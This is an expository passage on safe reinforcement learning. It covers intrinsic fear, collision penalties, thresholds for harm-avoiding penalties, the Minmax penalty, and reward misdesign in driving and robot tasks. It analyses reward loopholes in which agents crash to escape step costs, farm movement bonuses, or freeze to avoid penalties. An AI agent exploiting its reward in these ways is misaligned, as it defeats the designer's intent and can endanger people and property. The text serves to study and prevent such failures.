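In the corridor, suppose λ is 0.5 and the network gives cell 1 a danger of 0.8. Driving ahead from cell 2 is now worth −0.4 instead of 0, so the robot keeps its distance even when it makes no random moves. One collision can label several earlier states as dangerous, whereas the one-step update needed a new run for each cell. However, a state gets this label because a catastrophe followed it, even if a better action would have prevented the catastrophe, so the robot may learn to avoid places it could cross safely.

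The simplest test was a toy problem with a one-dimensional position, two actions and a reward that draws the agent towards the danger. Ordinary deep Q-networks kept having catastrophes, while every agent with intrinsic fear stopped having them within 14 runs. The next test was pole balancing, which BOXES had learned half a century earlier. An ordinary deep Q-network typically failed 4,000 to 5,000 times. With a short fear radius, some agents survived for millions of steps with only a few hundred failures, but others did badly. Their danger networks gave a clear warning for exactly the last five moves before a failure, when it was too late to save the pole. Lipton and colleagues lengthened the radius to 20 steps so that the warning would start while the agent could still recover.

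Results on Atari games, where every lost life counted as a catastrophe, were more mixed. Intrinsic fear brought more reward and fewer lost lives in *Asteroids*, and its largest improvement was in *Freeway*. In *Seaquest*, the agents scored much higher but lost lives about as often as before. The *Seaquest* result is evidence that the extra signal speeds up learning, but not that it makes the agent safer.

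The paper also proves that if rewards lie between 0 and 1, and an optimal policy has a probability of at most ε of being in a danger state, then adding the fear penalty reduces the average reward of the best policy by at most λ × ε. With λ at 0.5 and ε at 0.01, the loss is at most 0.005 per step. With λ at 40, the setting for the toy problem, the same ε allows a loss of up to 0.4 out of a possible 1. The theorem does not limit how many catastrophes the agent has. A second theorem shows that errors in the danger network matter less as its training examples accumulate, but the proof's upper limit on those errors contains a factor of 3,200, so the limit is weak until there are a great many examples.

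The method assumes that the agent can recognise a catastrophe once it has happened and that danger builds up over several steps. Lipton and colleagues expect it to fail where a single action can cause disaster from any state.

### Later versions of learned fear

*Pain-Inspired Intrinsic Reward For Deep Reinforcement Learning*, a 2018 master's thesis, later built a similar warning by training a network to predict collisions from a robot's camera and internal sensors. It also introduced a test with moving objects, called "robot dodge ball."

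*Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration* (Gao, Ding and colleagues, 2025) identified another reason why agents return to dangerous places: they underestimate the harm there. The agents in the study estimate future harm separately from reward and try to keep it low. If two actions both have a true expected harm of 1 but noisy estimates of 0.8 and 1.2, an agent that picks the lower figure underestimates the harm, and this error spreads to earlier states just as a penalty does. To correct it, the researchers stored unsafe states in a memory and increased the harm counted for any state resembling them. On eight simulated tasks, this greatly reduced violations of the safety limit while rewards stayed comparable. Adding a fixed amount of harm everywhere worked less well, and adding 5 led to more violations than adding 3. The memory holds only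 what the previous version of the policy encountered, so it corrects low estimates but, unlike the danger store of Lipton and colleagues, does not preserve old disasters.

Animals need far fewer examples than learning agents do. *Of Mice and Machines* (2025) compared mice with learning agents in an arena where a predator delivered blasts of air. The mice avoided the predator after one blast, while the agents typically needed several. Prioritised replay, a common technique that replays the most informative experiences more often, made the agents learn faster but barely changed their behaviour. Training worked best when half the experiences in each batch were negative, the same proportion Lipton and colleagues chose for their danger network. The paper acknowledges that the comparison favours the mice, because much of their caution comes from evolution.

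An agent might learn such fear without having an accident. In *Avoiding Death through Fear Intrinsic Conditioning*, Sanchez, Sahin and colleagues (2025) gave a network 38 short image sequences of an agent approaching danger and 38 safe ones. The network's warnings then served as penalties in a simulated street scene where stepping off the pavement ended the episode but carried no penalty of its own. Agents without the warnings lasted 115 steps on average, out of a maximum of 150. With the warnings, the average rose to 129 and 135 at two settings of the warning threshold but fell to 108 at the highest setting. The agents seldom reached the goal at any setting.

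An older kind of fear signal, which was always at least slightly negative, cut the average to 61 steps. Every further step brought another penalty, so the agent did best by stepping into the street and ending the episode. The signal was meant to prevent this accident but negatively reinforced it, in Skinner's sense, because the accident stopped the penalties.

### Driving on after a collision

Most programs for training robots to navigate end the episode at the first collision and move the robot to a new starting point. Ending the episode stops later rewards from making up for the collision, and moving the robot takes it away from the obstacle it has just failed to avoid. In *Do We Really Need Immediate Resets?* (May 2026), Wang, Zhang and colleagues still stopped later rewards from counting but delayed moving the robot.

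The robot that clipped a chair on its way to the dock shows why the first effect matters. The collision cost 5, and two steps later the dock paid 10. Counted from the moment of the collision, the return is −5 + 0.81 × 10 = 3.1, so the move that hit the chair has a positive value. The learner can prevent this by treating the collision as the end of the story:

target = r + γ × (1 − c) × max Q(s′, a′)

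Here c is 1 if the step caused a collision and 0 otherwise. For a collision, the target is r, which is −5, whatever the robot does afterwards. The learned value therefore covers only what happens up to the first collision, as *ReBound* (2026) explains. The action that caused the collision receives the full penalty, which can then spread to earlier decisions.

Whether rewards earned after a collision should count depends on whether a collision counts as failure when the robot is in use. In the tests of Wang and colleagues, any collision was a failure, so reaching the dock afterwards did not count. If a cleaning robot may brush against a curtain and carry on, its later rewards should count. *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* (2025) let simulated cars continue after colliding or leaving the road, subtracting 0.75 for each and adding 1 for reaching the goal. Before discounting,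 a car that collides once and still reaches the goal scores 0.25 more than one that stays where it is.

Wang and colleagues gave each episode a collision budget, K. The robot gained 10 points for reaching the goal and lost 10 for each collision, but the episode continued in the same scene until the robot had collided K times, reached the goal or run out of time. The replay buffer still recorded every collision as the end of an episode. It left out the first step after a collision, unless that step caused another collision, because the robot would otherwise learn to treat being pressed against an obstacle as an ordinary state to continue from.

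They trained each version ten times for 50,000 steps in a simulator. With a budget of two collisions, the success rate rose from 93 to 96% in the training environment and from 74 to 80% in one the robot had never seen. Learning speed improved more, with the robots reaching success rates of 50, 70 and 80% in at least 36.7% fewer steps than robots that started afresh after every collision. The robots apparently learned more from a second attempt at the same obstacle than from a new scene.

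With a budget of 50 attempts, robots did worse than under the usual practice throughout training, probably because a stuck robot fills the buffer with nearly identical collisions. Discarding collisions in which the robot's heading had changed by less than three degrees made the size of the budget matter much less. At a budget of 50, this filter removed 94% of the collisions. In trials with two wheeled robots and one four-legged robot, the policy trained with a budget of two got through narrow passages and cluttered offices where the conventional one got stuck or hit something. The paper describes these trials scene by scene but gives no success rates.

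*SEA-Nav* (2026), a method for training four-legged robots in a simulator, applies a penalty after a collision and returns the robot to a state about two seconds earlier, when it may still be able to avoid the obstacle. These rewinds are rare early in training, so that the robot can keep exploring after a collision and learn to reach the goal. They become more frequent as the robot gets better at reaching the goal, so it spends more of its time practising the moments before a collision.

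## The smallest penalty that makes avoidance worthwhile

Once a collision penalty reaches the decision that caused the collision, it still has to be large enough to change that decision. As the chair example showed, only its size relative to the other rewards matters, so a designer may pay 1 for reaching the dock or 1,000, provided the penalty and all the other rewards grow in proportion. (An exception is a learning method that adds a bonus of fixed size for acting unpredictably. Larger rewards then outweigh the bonus, and the agent becomes less random.)

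Adding the same number to every reward, by contrast, can change the best policy when the agent controls how long an episode lasts. A positive constant favours long episodes and a negative one favours short ones. The step cost, a small penalty that designers apply at every time step so that the agent finishes sooner, is one such negative constant.

### Crashing to end the episode

Suppose that each step carries a penalty of 1 and the goal is 20 steps away. A wall stands two steps away, and hitting it ends the episode with a further penalty of 10. Without discounting, driving to the goal gives a return of −20 and driving into the wall gives −2 − 10 = −12, so the best policy is to crash. Crashing remains best until the crash penalty exceeds 18, the total penalty for the 18 extra steps to the goal. The agents that stepped off the pavement to stop a run of fear penalties raised their return in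 the same way.

A reward at the goal lowers the threshold. In general the penalty must exceed

c × (n_goal − n_wall) − R

where c is the step cost, n_goal and n_wall are the numbers of steps to the goal and the wall, and R is the reward for reaching the goal. If the goal pays 10, any penalty above 8 is enough. But if the robot starts 100 steps from the goal, with the wall still two steps away, the penalty has to exceed 88. A penalty that worked in a small room may therefore fail in a warehouse, although neither the wall nor the robot has changed.

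Discounting also lowers the threshold in this example, because it shrinks the step penalties late in the long drive more than it shrinks a wall penalty two steps away. With γ at 0.9 and no reward at the goal, the penalties for the 20 steps add up to only 8.78, and a wall penalty above 7.65 keeps the robot off the wall.

Adding 1 to the reward for every step cancels the step cost, so reaching the goal returns 0 and any penalty at all makes the wall the worse choice. If another 1 is added, the robot does best by driving around forever without reaching the goal. Standard simulations of walking robots include such a constant, called an alive bonus, which the robot receives at every step until it falls. Thomas and colleagues removed this bonus when they tested their penalty method, because it would have built a reward for safety into the task.

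### Paying to avoid a risk

The wall in that example was certain to cause a collision. More often a short route carries some chance of one, and a longer route carries less. The detour is then worth taking when

reduction in collision probability × penalty > cost of the detour.

If the detour takes 10 more steps and each step reduces the total reward by 0.05, the detour reduces it by 0.5. If the detour removes a 2% risk of collision, the collision penalty has to exceed 0.5 / 0.02 = 25 to make it worthwhile. This assumes that the robot carries on after a collision as if nothing had happened. If a collision also makes the robot lose a dock reward of 10, that loss counts toward the 25, and an explicit penalty of roughly 15 is enough.

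A designer can also use the rule in reverse, to work out how much delay a given penalty justifies. If each step subtracts 0.05 from the score, a penalty of 25 makes it worth taking up to 500 extra steps to prevent one certain collision. If a step lasts a tenth of a second, that is 50 seconds of driving. Many people could say whether a 50-second delay is reasonable to avoid a scratched table leg or a bruised ankle, while few have an opinion about whether a collision should score −25.

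The rarer the hazard, the larger the penalty has to be. When a chair blocked the direct route to the dock on half of all days, the detour reduced the robot's return by about 1.39, and any penalty above 3.08 justified it, so the penalty of 5 was more than enough. If the chair is in the way only one day in ten, the threshold rises to 15.4, and a robot with a penalty of 5 gets a higher return by taking the direct route and hitting the chair whenever it is there. A designer might accept those collisions with a chair, but not if the obstacle were a toddler.

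Some risks can be reduced but never eliminated. Suppose each further detour of 10 steps halves the remaining risk. The first detour removes 2 percentage points and needs a penalty of 25 to be worthwhile. The second removes 1 point and needs a penalty of 50, and the third needs 100. No finite penalty justifies every detour, so the agent will always stop taking them while some risk remains.

### Harm that arrives after a delay

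A finite penalty can be more effective when the agent is able to avoid harm with certainty. Thomas and colleagues calculated how large the penalty must be when the agent's current state and action fully determine its next state. It must outweigh any reward the agent can earn between entering an irrecoverable state and coming to harm.

In their model an agent that reaches an unsafe state stays there and receives −C at every step from then on. Every other reward lies between r_min and r_max, and harm follows at most H steps after an irreversible mistake. The derivation compares the best that can happen after a mistake with the worst that can happen without one. After the mistake, the agent earns at most r_max for H steps and then −C for ever, which comes to

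[r_max × (1 − γᴴ) − C × γᴴ] / (1 − γ).

An agent that stays safe for ever earns at least r_min / (1 − γ). The safe choice is certain to win if the second quantity is larger than the first, and rearranging that condition gives

C > (r_max − r_min) / γᴴ − r_max.

Because C recurs at every step, a designer who applies a single penalty at the moment of harm has to divide C by 1 − γ to set the penalty's size. When γ is 0.99, the penalty is 100 times C.

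| Longest delay before harm (H) | C, rewards from 0 to 1 | Equivalent single penalty | C, rewards from −1 to 0 | Equivalent single penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 steps | 0.106 | 10.6 | 1.106 | 110.6 |
| 100 steps | 1.73 | 173 | 2.73 | 273 |
| 500 steps | 151 | 15,100 | 152 | 15,200 |

The figure of 10.6 is easy to check. In ten steps at a reward of 1, an agent can earn 9.56 after discounting. A penalty of 10.6 that arrives ten steps later is discounted to 0.904 × 10.6, which just cancels those earnings. For this short delay, the penalty is about a tenth of 100, the most the agent could ever earn. The threshold grows exponentially with longer delays, and a machine that takes 500 steps to crash needs a penalty 150 times that maximum. Shortening H, for example by marking a dangerous speed as unsafe instead of waiting for the crash, would lower the threshold far more effectively than any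 change to the rewards.

Lowering every reward by 1 raises C by exactly 1, whatever the delay. Nothing ends early in this model, so shifting every reward, including the one in the unsafe state, doesn't change the best policy. But the single penalty rises from 10.6 to 110.6, because a safe agent may now lose 1 per step forever, for a total of 100, and a crash would spare it that loss. This is the same problem as the robot at the wall, but with a goal so far away that the robot never reaches it.

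The bound is sufficient, but a much smaller penalty is often enough. The bound covers the worst case, in which the agent earns the maximum reward at every step on the way to disaster and the minimum reward forever if it avoids disaster, and few tasks are that extreme. It also assumes that the designer has marked the unsafe states correctly, that H is at least as long as the real delay, and that the agent knows the true value of every action.

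The last assumption is the hardest to meet. Thomas and colleagues prove a weaker result for an agent that relies on a learned model of its own movements. The model must predict a set of possible next states that always includes the true one, and the agent must judge each action by the worst state in the set. If some action then looks at least as good as earning r_min forever, the agent's preferred action is safe. In unfamiliar situations, the set may be so wide that no action passes this test, and the theorem doesn't apply.

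The robots in the experiments had to move forward without falling over or, in one case, without touching the ground with their heads. The program recomputed C in each episode from the lowest and highest rewards it had seen so far. With C set to 0, it learned about as quickly but had more accidents. Looking ahead ten steps worked slightly better than looking ahead five. A longer look-ahead is more likely to cover the real delay, but it also gives errors in the model more steps to build up.

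Thomas and colleagues also set C to fixed values by hand. Larger values led to substantially fewer accidents but slower progress on the task. A learner has only estimates, so a larger C can make it avoid actions whose results it cannot yet predict. Raising C beyond the threshold would not change the behavior of an agent with perfect knowledge.

#### Machines with some randomness

An appendix outlines an extension to machines whose movements are partly random. An action counts as too risky if the probability of eventual harm is at least p however well the agent behaves afterwards, and such an action must lead to harm within H steps with a probability of at least q. The formula for C then divides by q × γᴴ − p, so it gives a usable penalty only if that difference is positive. But according to the appendix, q cannot exceed p, so the difference is never positive and no penalty satisfies the condition.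 The problem comes from actions close to the threshold. If the threshold is 1%, an action with a 1.01% risk of harm is hardly worse than one with a 0.99% risk, and no penalty can guarantee that the second is preferable whatever rewards the two earn.

The extension does work if the risks fall into two well-separated groups. Suppose every action either has less than a 1% risk of harm or is at least 50% likely to cause harm within ten steps. With rewards from 0 to 1 and γ = 0.99, the penalty C must then exceed 1.24, nearly twelve times the value for a machine without randomness.

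### When a penalty works like a prohibition

Thomas and colleagues assume a known limit on the delay before harm. In *Safe Value Functions*, Massiani, Heim and colleagues (2021) asked more generally when a penalty produces the same behaviour as a strict ban on failure. They start from the viability kernel, the set of all states from which the machine can still avoid failure indefinitely. A machine under such a ban must never leave this set. They prove, under mild conditions and again for a machine without randomness, that some finite penalty, and every larger one, makes the best policy both safe and as rewarding as any policy that obeys the ban.

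Penalties and prohibitions differ less than the earlier contrast suggested, because a perfect agent behaves as though the collision were forbidden once the penalty is high enough to outweigh the largest reward in the task. A designer who later adds a bigger reward has to check the penalty again. Massiani and colleagues show how the smallest sufficient penalty depends on the rewards, the discount factor and the time to failure, but they say it is often impossible to compute. They still advise keeping the penalty close to that minimum, because a very large one can cause problems during learning.

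The equivalence fails if the learning method rewards the agent for keeping its behaviour partly random, as many methods do to encourage exploration. Such an agent chooses better actions more often but never rules any action out completely. Suppose that driving safely has a value of 0, crashing has a value of minus the penalty, and the agent chooses each action with a probability proportional to e raised to the power of its value. A penalty of 5 then leaves a 0.67% chance of crashing at each such choice, and a penalty of 10 leaves 0.0045%. *Viability of Future Actions* (2025) proves more generally that, with this reward for randomness, a large enough finite penalty can make the agent as close to perfectly safe as the designer chooses, but not perfectly safe. The program that Thomas and colleagues tested uses this type of learning, which is one reason to expect occasional accidents from it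 even with C above their bound.

### The Minmax penalty

The bounds so far depend on how quickly harm follows a mistake. When outcomes depend heavily on chance, the designer also needs to know how much the agent's choices affect the risk. In *ROSARL*, Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues (2023) combined both factors in their Minmax penalty, which is meant to keep an agent safe whatever rewards the task offers. They call a policy safe if no other policy is less likely to end in an unsafe state, so a safe policy may still fail often where harm is hard to avoid.

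Their setting has no discounting, and every episode ends either in a safe exit or in an unsafe one. Two properties of the environment determine the penalty. The diameter, D, is the largest expected number of steps before an episode ends, taken over all starting states and all policies that are sure to end it. Controllability, C, measures how much difference the agent's choices make. (It has nothing to do with the C in the previous bound.) For any two policies, one finds the state in which their chances of ending safely differ most, and C is the smallest such difference over all pairs of policies. It is 1 if the choice of policy settles the outcome and approaches 0 as chance takes over. The reward for entering an unsafe state should then be just below

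min{R_min, (R_min − R_max) × D / C}

where R_min and R_max are the lowest and highest rewards in the task.

This formula applies the detour rule to the worst case. The product (R_max − R_min) × D is an upper limit on how much more task reward a dangerous policy could earn than a safe one in a whole episode, and C is the smallest reduction in risk that a safer policy might offer. Dividing the product by C gives a penalty large enough to outweigh any extra task reward from a more dangerous policy. This can be much larger than a given case requires. With step rewards of −0.05, a goal reward of 1, a diameter of 50 steps and a controllability of 0.02, the formula gives 2,625, whereas the detour in the earlier example needed only 25.

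Taken literally, the definition of controllability makes C equal 0 whenever two different policies are equally safe, and the formula then breaks down. This happens, for example, when both ways around an obstacle are perfectly safe for a robot. Comparing only policies that differ in safety fixes this, and the proof that the penalty is large enough still works.

#### Is the formula exact?

The 2023 paper makes the stronger claim that any penalty smaller than the formula's leads to unsafe behaviour. A case with a single decision disproves this. In an environment whose task rewards lie between 0 and 1, an agent chooses between a safe exit with a reward of 1 and an unsafe exit with a reward of −0.5. The episode ends after one step and the choice determines the outcome, so D and C are both 1, and the formula gives −1 for the unsafe exit. But −0.5 is already enough to make the agent choose the safe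 exit, and it would be enough even if the safe exit's reward were 0, the lowest allowed.

In the paper's own introductory example, the formula also gives a larger penalty than necessary when moves can go wrong. An agent starts one step from an unsafe exit and two steps from a safe one, and each step costs 1. Each move goes wrong with probability e. If the first move goes wrong, the agent heads towards the other exit, and if a move from the halfway state before the safe exit goes wrong, the agent stays where it is. When e is below one half, the agent should aim for the safe exit whenever the expected cost of that route, 1 + 1/(1 − e), is less than the penalty. With e at 0, the penalty therefore has to exceed 2, which matches the formula, 2/(1 − 2e). With e at 0.25, it has to exceed 2.33, but the formula gives 4. With e at 0.4, it has to exceed 2.67, but the formula gives 10.

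The error is in the second half of the proof, which substitutes a positive number for a difference in probabilities that cannot be positive. The first half, which shows that a penalty above the formula's value is enough, doesn't depend on that step. Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues (2024) no longer treat the formula as exact in a poster also titled *ROSARL*. They define the Minmax penalty as the smallest one that produces safe policies regardless of the task's rewards, and give lower and upper bounds on it. They also report that computing it accurately is NP-hard, so no known method would stay fast as the environment grows.

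### Letting the agent estimate its own penalty

The practical method avoids the calculation. The agent records the lowest and highest rewards it has received and the lowest and highest values it has estimated for any state. When it enters an unsafe state, the program replaces the reward for that step with the lowest estimated value minus the highest, or with the lowest reward if that is smaller. If the agent's estimates run from −3 to 5 and it has received no reward below −8, the reward for the next collision is −8.

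The rule treats controllability as 1, which is too optimistic where chance plays a part. Nangue Tasse and colleagues expect the value estimates to make up for this, because each accident lowers the value of the states around it, which widens the range of values and makes the next penalty larger. The same feedback could also make the penalty grow without limit. When the robot is about to crash whatever it does, the value of its state eventually falls to about minus the penalty. The next penalty is then the old one plus the highest value, so if the highest value is positive, the penalty keeps growing as long as such accidents continue.

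The method can also start with too small a penalty, because most learning programs discount later rewards but the theory behind the formula does not. With rewards from 0 to 1 and a discount factor γ of 0.99, the range of values before any accidents is at most 100. The bound of Thomas and colleagues exceeds 100 when harm can take more than 69 steps to arrive. With a long enough delay, the first penalties could therefore be too small to outweigh the most tempting mistakes.

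The newest version, *An Unreasonably Simple Approach to Safe RL* (Nangue Tasse, Nemecek and colleagues, 2026), is built around this rule and uses only the gap between the highest and lowest estimated values as the penalty. Its abstract presents the method as an addition to any reinforcement learning algorithm, with no new settings to tune. This is easier to defend than a claim to an exact threshold, which the abstract does not make.

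#### Lava and Safety Gym

The 2023 experiments began with a small grid containing a goal, a wall and a patch of lava. The agent received 1 for reaching the goal and −0.1 for each step, and a random action replaced its chosen one on a quarter of its moves. Nangue Tasse and colleagues varied the reward for entering the lava from 0 to −5. The agent learned policies that often ended in the lava when the penalty was small, and took longer to learn when it was large. Using the penalty it estimated for itself, the agent had a low failure rate without the longest learning times.

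They then varied the probability of a random move from 0 to 0.5, training 70 agents at each setting. The learned penalty increased with the randomness but stayed between roughly 1 and 3. The failure rate also rose, which was unavoidable because the agent started right beside the lava.

The harder tests used Safety Gym, a collection of simulated robot tasks from OpenAI. A simple robot had to reach a series of goals on a flat surface scattered with hazards. Nangue Tasse and colleagues changed the task so that touching a hazard ended the episode with a reward of −1. They tested TRPO, a standard learning algorithm, with and without the estimated penalty, along with two methods that learn under a separate limit on harm. TRPO with the estimated penalty had far fewer failures but lower returns than the other three methods, which earned high returns but kept colliding with hazards. Part of the reward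 was for moving towards the goal, so taking the longer way round a hazard earned less.

That result is good evidence that −1 was too small a penalty for this task. It is weaker evidence for the value of estimating the penalty, because the Safety Gym tests, unlike the lava grid, included no sweep of fixed penalties. An engineer who tried −5 and −20 by hand might have found one that worked just as well. The advantage of the automatic rule is that the engineer doesn't have to repeat that search in every new environment, which would cause collisions with a real robot.

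In a simpler task with one large obstacle, random moves made little difference to the failure rate or the returns, even when they replaced half the robot's choices. The method did worse in the original version of the first task, where the robot can drive through a hazard and carry on. The robot still had fewer violations than with the comparison methods, but it struggled to earn reward. The theory assumes that the agent receives the penalty once, at the end of an episode. Here the robot received it at every step it spent inside a hazard, so it could incur a penalty on the scale of the whole task ten times in a single crossing.

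## Penalties too small and too large for the task

Before training begins, a designer can check whether a collision penalty is too small. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, do this by comparing three outcomes for a self-driving car: completing its trip, staying parked, and driving well until it crashes halfway. Almost anyone would rank the completed trip first and the crash last. If a reward function scores the crash above staying parked, the penalty is too small.

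When the ranking is right, there is one level of crash risk at which setting out scores the same on average as staying parked. Knox and colleagues call this the indifference point. It satisfies

parked = p × completed + (1 − p) × crashed

where each word stands for the return of that outcome, without discounting, and p is the probability of completing the trip. A car that crashes less often than this earns more by driving, and a car that crashes more often earns more by staying where it is. The calculation turns a penalty into a crash rate, which people can compare with the record of human drivers.

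Suppose that a car earns 10 for each kilometre it drives, so a 10-kilometre trip earns 100, and that a parked car earns 0. With a penalty of 150, a crash halfway scores 50 − 150 = −100, so p is one half, and the car breaks even when it completes one trip for every crash. It then drives 10 + 5 = 15 kilometres per crash, which is also the distance it needs to earn back 150. By this rule, a designer who will accept no more than one crash in a million kilometres needs a penalty of 10 million. With any penalty below 50, crashing halfway scores better than staying parked.

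### Driving rewards that accept too many crashes

Knox and colleagues reviewed 19 publications on reinforcement learning for driving and studied ten of them closely, usually by corresponding with the researchers. They could score nine of the ten reward functions. Seven gave the crash halfway a higher return than staying parked. The other two got the order right, but none of the nine required safer driving than that of a drunk 16- or 17-year-old in the United States. For this comparison, Knox and colleagues took the police-reported crash rate of that age group and multiplied it by 37 to allow for alcohol. Under the strictest of the nine reward functions, driving still paid at 2,000 times the resulting crash rate. The police don't hear about every scrape, so the human figures are too low, but hardly by a factor of that size. (One of the nine came from a racing video game, where crashes matter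 less.)

Even a tiny penalty is enough if the car can avoid a crash without losing any progress, so a low indifference point does not mean that the trained car will crash that often. A small penalty can fail when avoiding a crash takes extra time. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner, 2024) gives the example of a car that drives into an obstacle because waiting would reduce its total reward more, just as the robot with a penalty for each step earned the most reward by hitting the wall. Something similar may explain the preliminary runs in *Positive Safety Margins from Artificial Potential Field Reward Augmentation* (2026). When collisions ended the episode, a robot arm with no penalty for closeness came to collide in every episode.

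Several more recent reward functions also make the expected reward for driving positive at very high risks of collision. *Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) gives a car 100 for reaching its goal at an intersection and −50 for a collision. On those two terms alone, the expected reward is positive until two-thirds of trips end in a collision. *Ethics-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning for Rare-Event Risk Control in Interactive Urban Driving* (2025) gives 25 for arriving, −10 for hitting another vehicle and −15 for hitting a pedestrian or cyclist. On those terms alone, the expected reward is positive as long as the chance of hitting a pedestrian is below 62.5%. Both designs include other rewards and penalties at every step, which would shift these figures. In *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play*, where cars carry on after a collision, the expected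 reward for setting out is positive until a car averages 1.33 collisions per trip.

In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, Sisask et al. (2026) vary the indifference point between cars to fill the simulated roads with a mixture of drivers. Each car earns 0.25 for every waypoint it reaches, and the collision penalty is C × (1 + 0.1v), where v is the speed in metres per second and C is a random number between 0 and 1. At 10 metres per second, a car with a C of 1 needs eight waypoints to offset the penalty for a crash, while a car with a C of 0.1 needs one. Each car's network receives its own C as an input.

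A reward function can score most crashes above staying parked and still produce a good driver. In *CaRL*, Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues (2025) give a car 100 points for completing its route, spread evenly along the way. A collision ends the episode and subtracts 1 point, so a crash halfway earns 49 points, and any crash after the first 1% of the route scores higher than staying parked. Yet in CARLA, a driving simulator, the trained program outscored every other learned program they tested, and it hit far fewer pedestrians and vehicles than two earlier programs trained by reinforcement learning. It also came first among learned programs on nuPlan, a test built from recorded traffic, although for that test they added a constant bonus for every frame the car survived.

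The small penalty was enough because a crash also forfeits the rest of the route. Crashing halfway earns 51 points less than finishing, so a car that can finish has a strong reason to do so. But nothing in this reward would make the car stay parked in a snowstorm, as a sensible person might, and the indifference point matters most for the decision whether to drive at all.

### Why a beginner stops moving

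The penalty of 10 million that matches one crash in a million kilometres would stop most cars from learning to drive at all. Suppose that a beginner crashes on 19 trips out of 20, always halfway. Its average return from driving is 0.05 × 100 + 0.95 × (50 − penalty), which is above 0 only if the penalty is below about 55. The largest penalty at which driving still pays rises as the car improves:

| Share of trips that end in a crash | Largest penalty at which driving pays |
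|---|---|
| 95% | 55 |
| 50% | 150 |
| 10% | 950 |
| 1% | 9,950 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 99,950 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 9,999,950 |

Knox and colleagues discuss an argument against their own test, which is that a large penalty can keep a beginner from learning to drive. With a penalty of 10 million, the beginner correctly learns that it is not fit to drive and stays parked, so it gets no more practice and never becomes fit. Staying parked is a learned response that prevents the experience that would correct it, much as jumping the barrier did for Solomon's dogs.

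An agent can also stop exploring before it ever finds the goal. Singh and Makhabel (2026), in *Language-Guided Hierarchical Locomotion for Small-Scale Bipedal Robots*, trained a program to steer a two-legged robot, 25 centimetres tall, through an S-shaped maze. The only way forward is through gaps at the ends of the walls, where an untrained agent is likely to bump into something. They chose a penalty of 0.5 for touching a wall, which they call deliberately moderate. They explain that an agent given too strong a penalty avoids walls altogether and never learns to go through the gaps. If the penalty is too weak, the agent slides along the walls, which works in the flat simulation used for training but fails when the robot has a three-dimensional body.

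The program receives a total reward of 50 for progressing through the whole maze and another 100 for reaching the goal. The penalty for one wall touch cancels the progress reward from about three steps at full speed. The trained program reached the goal in all of its last 100 evaluation runs and touched a wall on fewer than 5% of its steps.

#### Paying the agent to move

Singh and Makhabel also add 0.02 to the reward for every time step in which the robot moves forward at a reasonable speed, so that it doesn't stand still to avoid penalties. *GLST* (2026), which trains robots to visit a series of goals, uses a constant penalty per time step for the same purpose. But a step penalty again creates a risk that the agent will crash to end the episode.

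In *Nonholonomic Narrow Dead-End Escape with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Xiong, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a car-like robot to get out of narrow dead ends. The robot earns 500 for escaping and loses 100 for a minor collision and 500 for a crash. The penalties are large because a collision can leave the car stuck in a position it can't recover from, and could damage a real robot. To discourage the robot from freezing, they add its speed and turning rate to the reward at every step, although a bonus for moving can create a different loophole.

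According to their formulas, a car that shuffles back and forth at full speed with its wheels fully turned earns about 4.6 per step, or about 2,290 over a 500-step episode. That is far more than the reward for escaping. Escaping is still worth more after discounting, because with γ at 0.99 the whole shuffle is worth only about 455. With γ at 0.995 the shuffle would be worth about 840, so a car that had learned the task perfectly would never leave the dead end.

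Besides avoiding large penalties, agents may stand still because they earn rewards while stationary. Jaeger and colleagues retrained Roach, an older driving program whose reward includes separate terms for speed, position and direction. When they raised the number of experiences in each training batch from 256 to 1,024, Roach's driving score fell from 34 to 2. On many routes the car had learned to stand still, because a stationary car in the right place still earns the rewards for position and direction. Lowering the collision penalty would not remove that incentive.

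### Rare crashes and very large errors

A large penalty can also cause numerical trouble for an agent that already drives well. Neural networks usually learn values by minimizing squared error. An error of 500 produces 250,000 times the loss of an error of 1, and a gradient 500 times as large. Because the network uses the same weights for many states, one crash can distort its estimates for unrelated states.

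The estimate for the dangerous state itself also becomes unsteady. If one visit in 1,000 to a state ends in a crash with a penalty of 10,000, and all other visits return 0, the state's true value is −10. With a learning rate of 0.01, a single crash lowers the estimate by about 100, ten times the size of the true value. Each visit without a crash then moves the estimate back towards 0. It passes −10 after about 230 such visits and keeps rising until the next crash. The estimate is right on average, but it is nearly always too low or too high. A lower learning rate would make it steadier but slow the rest of the learning.

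Engineers often deal with this by clipping rewards, which means cutting them off at a fixed limit. DeepMind's 2015 program for Atari games clipped rewards at 1 and −1 so that the same settings would work for games with very different scores. If a robot's penalty is 10 for a scratch and 10,000 for a wreck, the same clipping turns both into −1. A reward of 100 for reaching the goal becomes 1, so driving has a positive average reward until half of all trips end in a wreck, however large a penalty the designer originally set. Many driving rewards have a similar fault even without clipping. Abouelazm and colleagues point out that the common fixed collision penalty is the same for a minor bump at low speed as for hitting a pedestrian at high speed.

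Another method clips the error instead of the reward. This limits how much a single experience can change the network, but it also means that rare disasters have almost no effect on the estimate. In the example with one crash in 1,000 visits, suppose errors are clipped at 1. The crash then pushes the estimate down with a strength of 1, while the other 999 visits push it back up. These balance when the estimate is about −0.001, although the true value is −10. The estimate would settle at the same value whether the penalty was 10 or 10 million.

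Normalisation divides all the rewards by the same number, which keeps their proportions and so leaves the best policy unchanged. But if it shrinks a penalty of 10 million to 1, it also shrinks the reward of 100 for completing a trip to 0.00001, which would be much smaller than the network's ordinary errors.

Programs often calculate the divisor from recent results, so it changes during training. Suppose every trip returns either 100 or −1,000 and the program divides by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the returns vary. If one trip in ten ends in a crash, the standard deviation is 330 and a crash counts as about −3. Once the agent crashes only once in 1,000 trips, the standard deviation falls to 35 and a crash counts as about −29. The large errors therefore come back as crashes become rare.

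### Punishing a robot arm

Even a small penalty can slow learning. In *Improving Robot Motor Learning with Negatively Valenced Reinforcement Signals*, Navarro-Guerrero, Lowe and Wermter (2017) simulated one shoulder joint and one elbow joint in the arm of NAO, a small humanoid robot. The agent earned a reward of 10 for bringing the hand within 10 millimetres of a target. A damage signal grew as a joint approached its limit within the outermost 10% of its range at either end.

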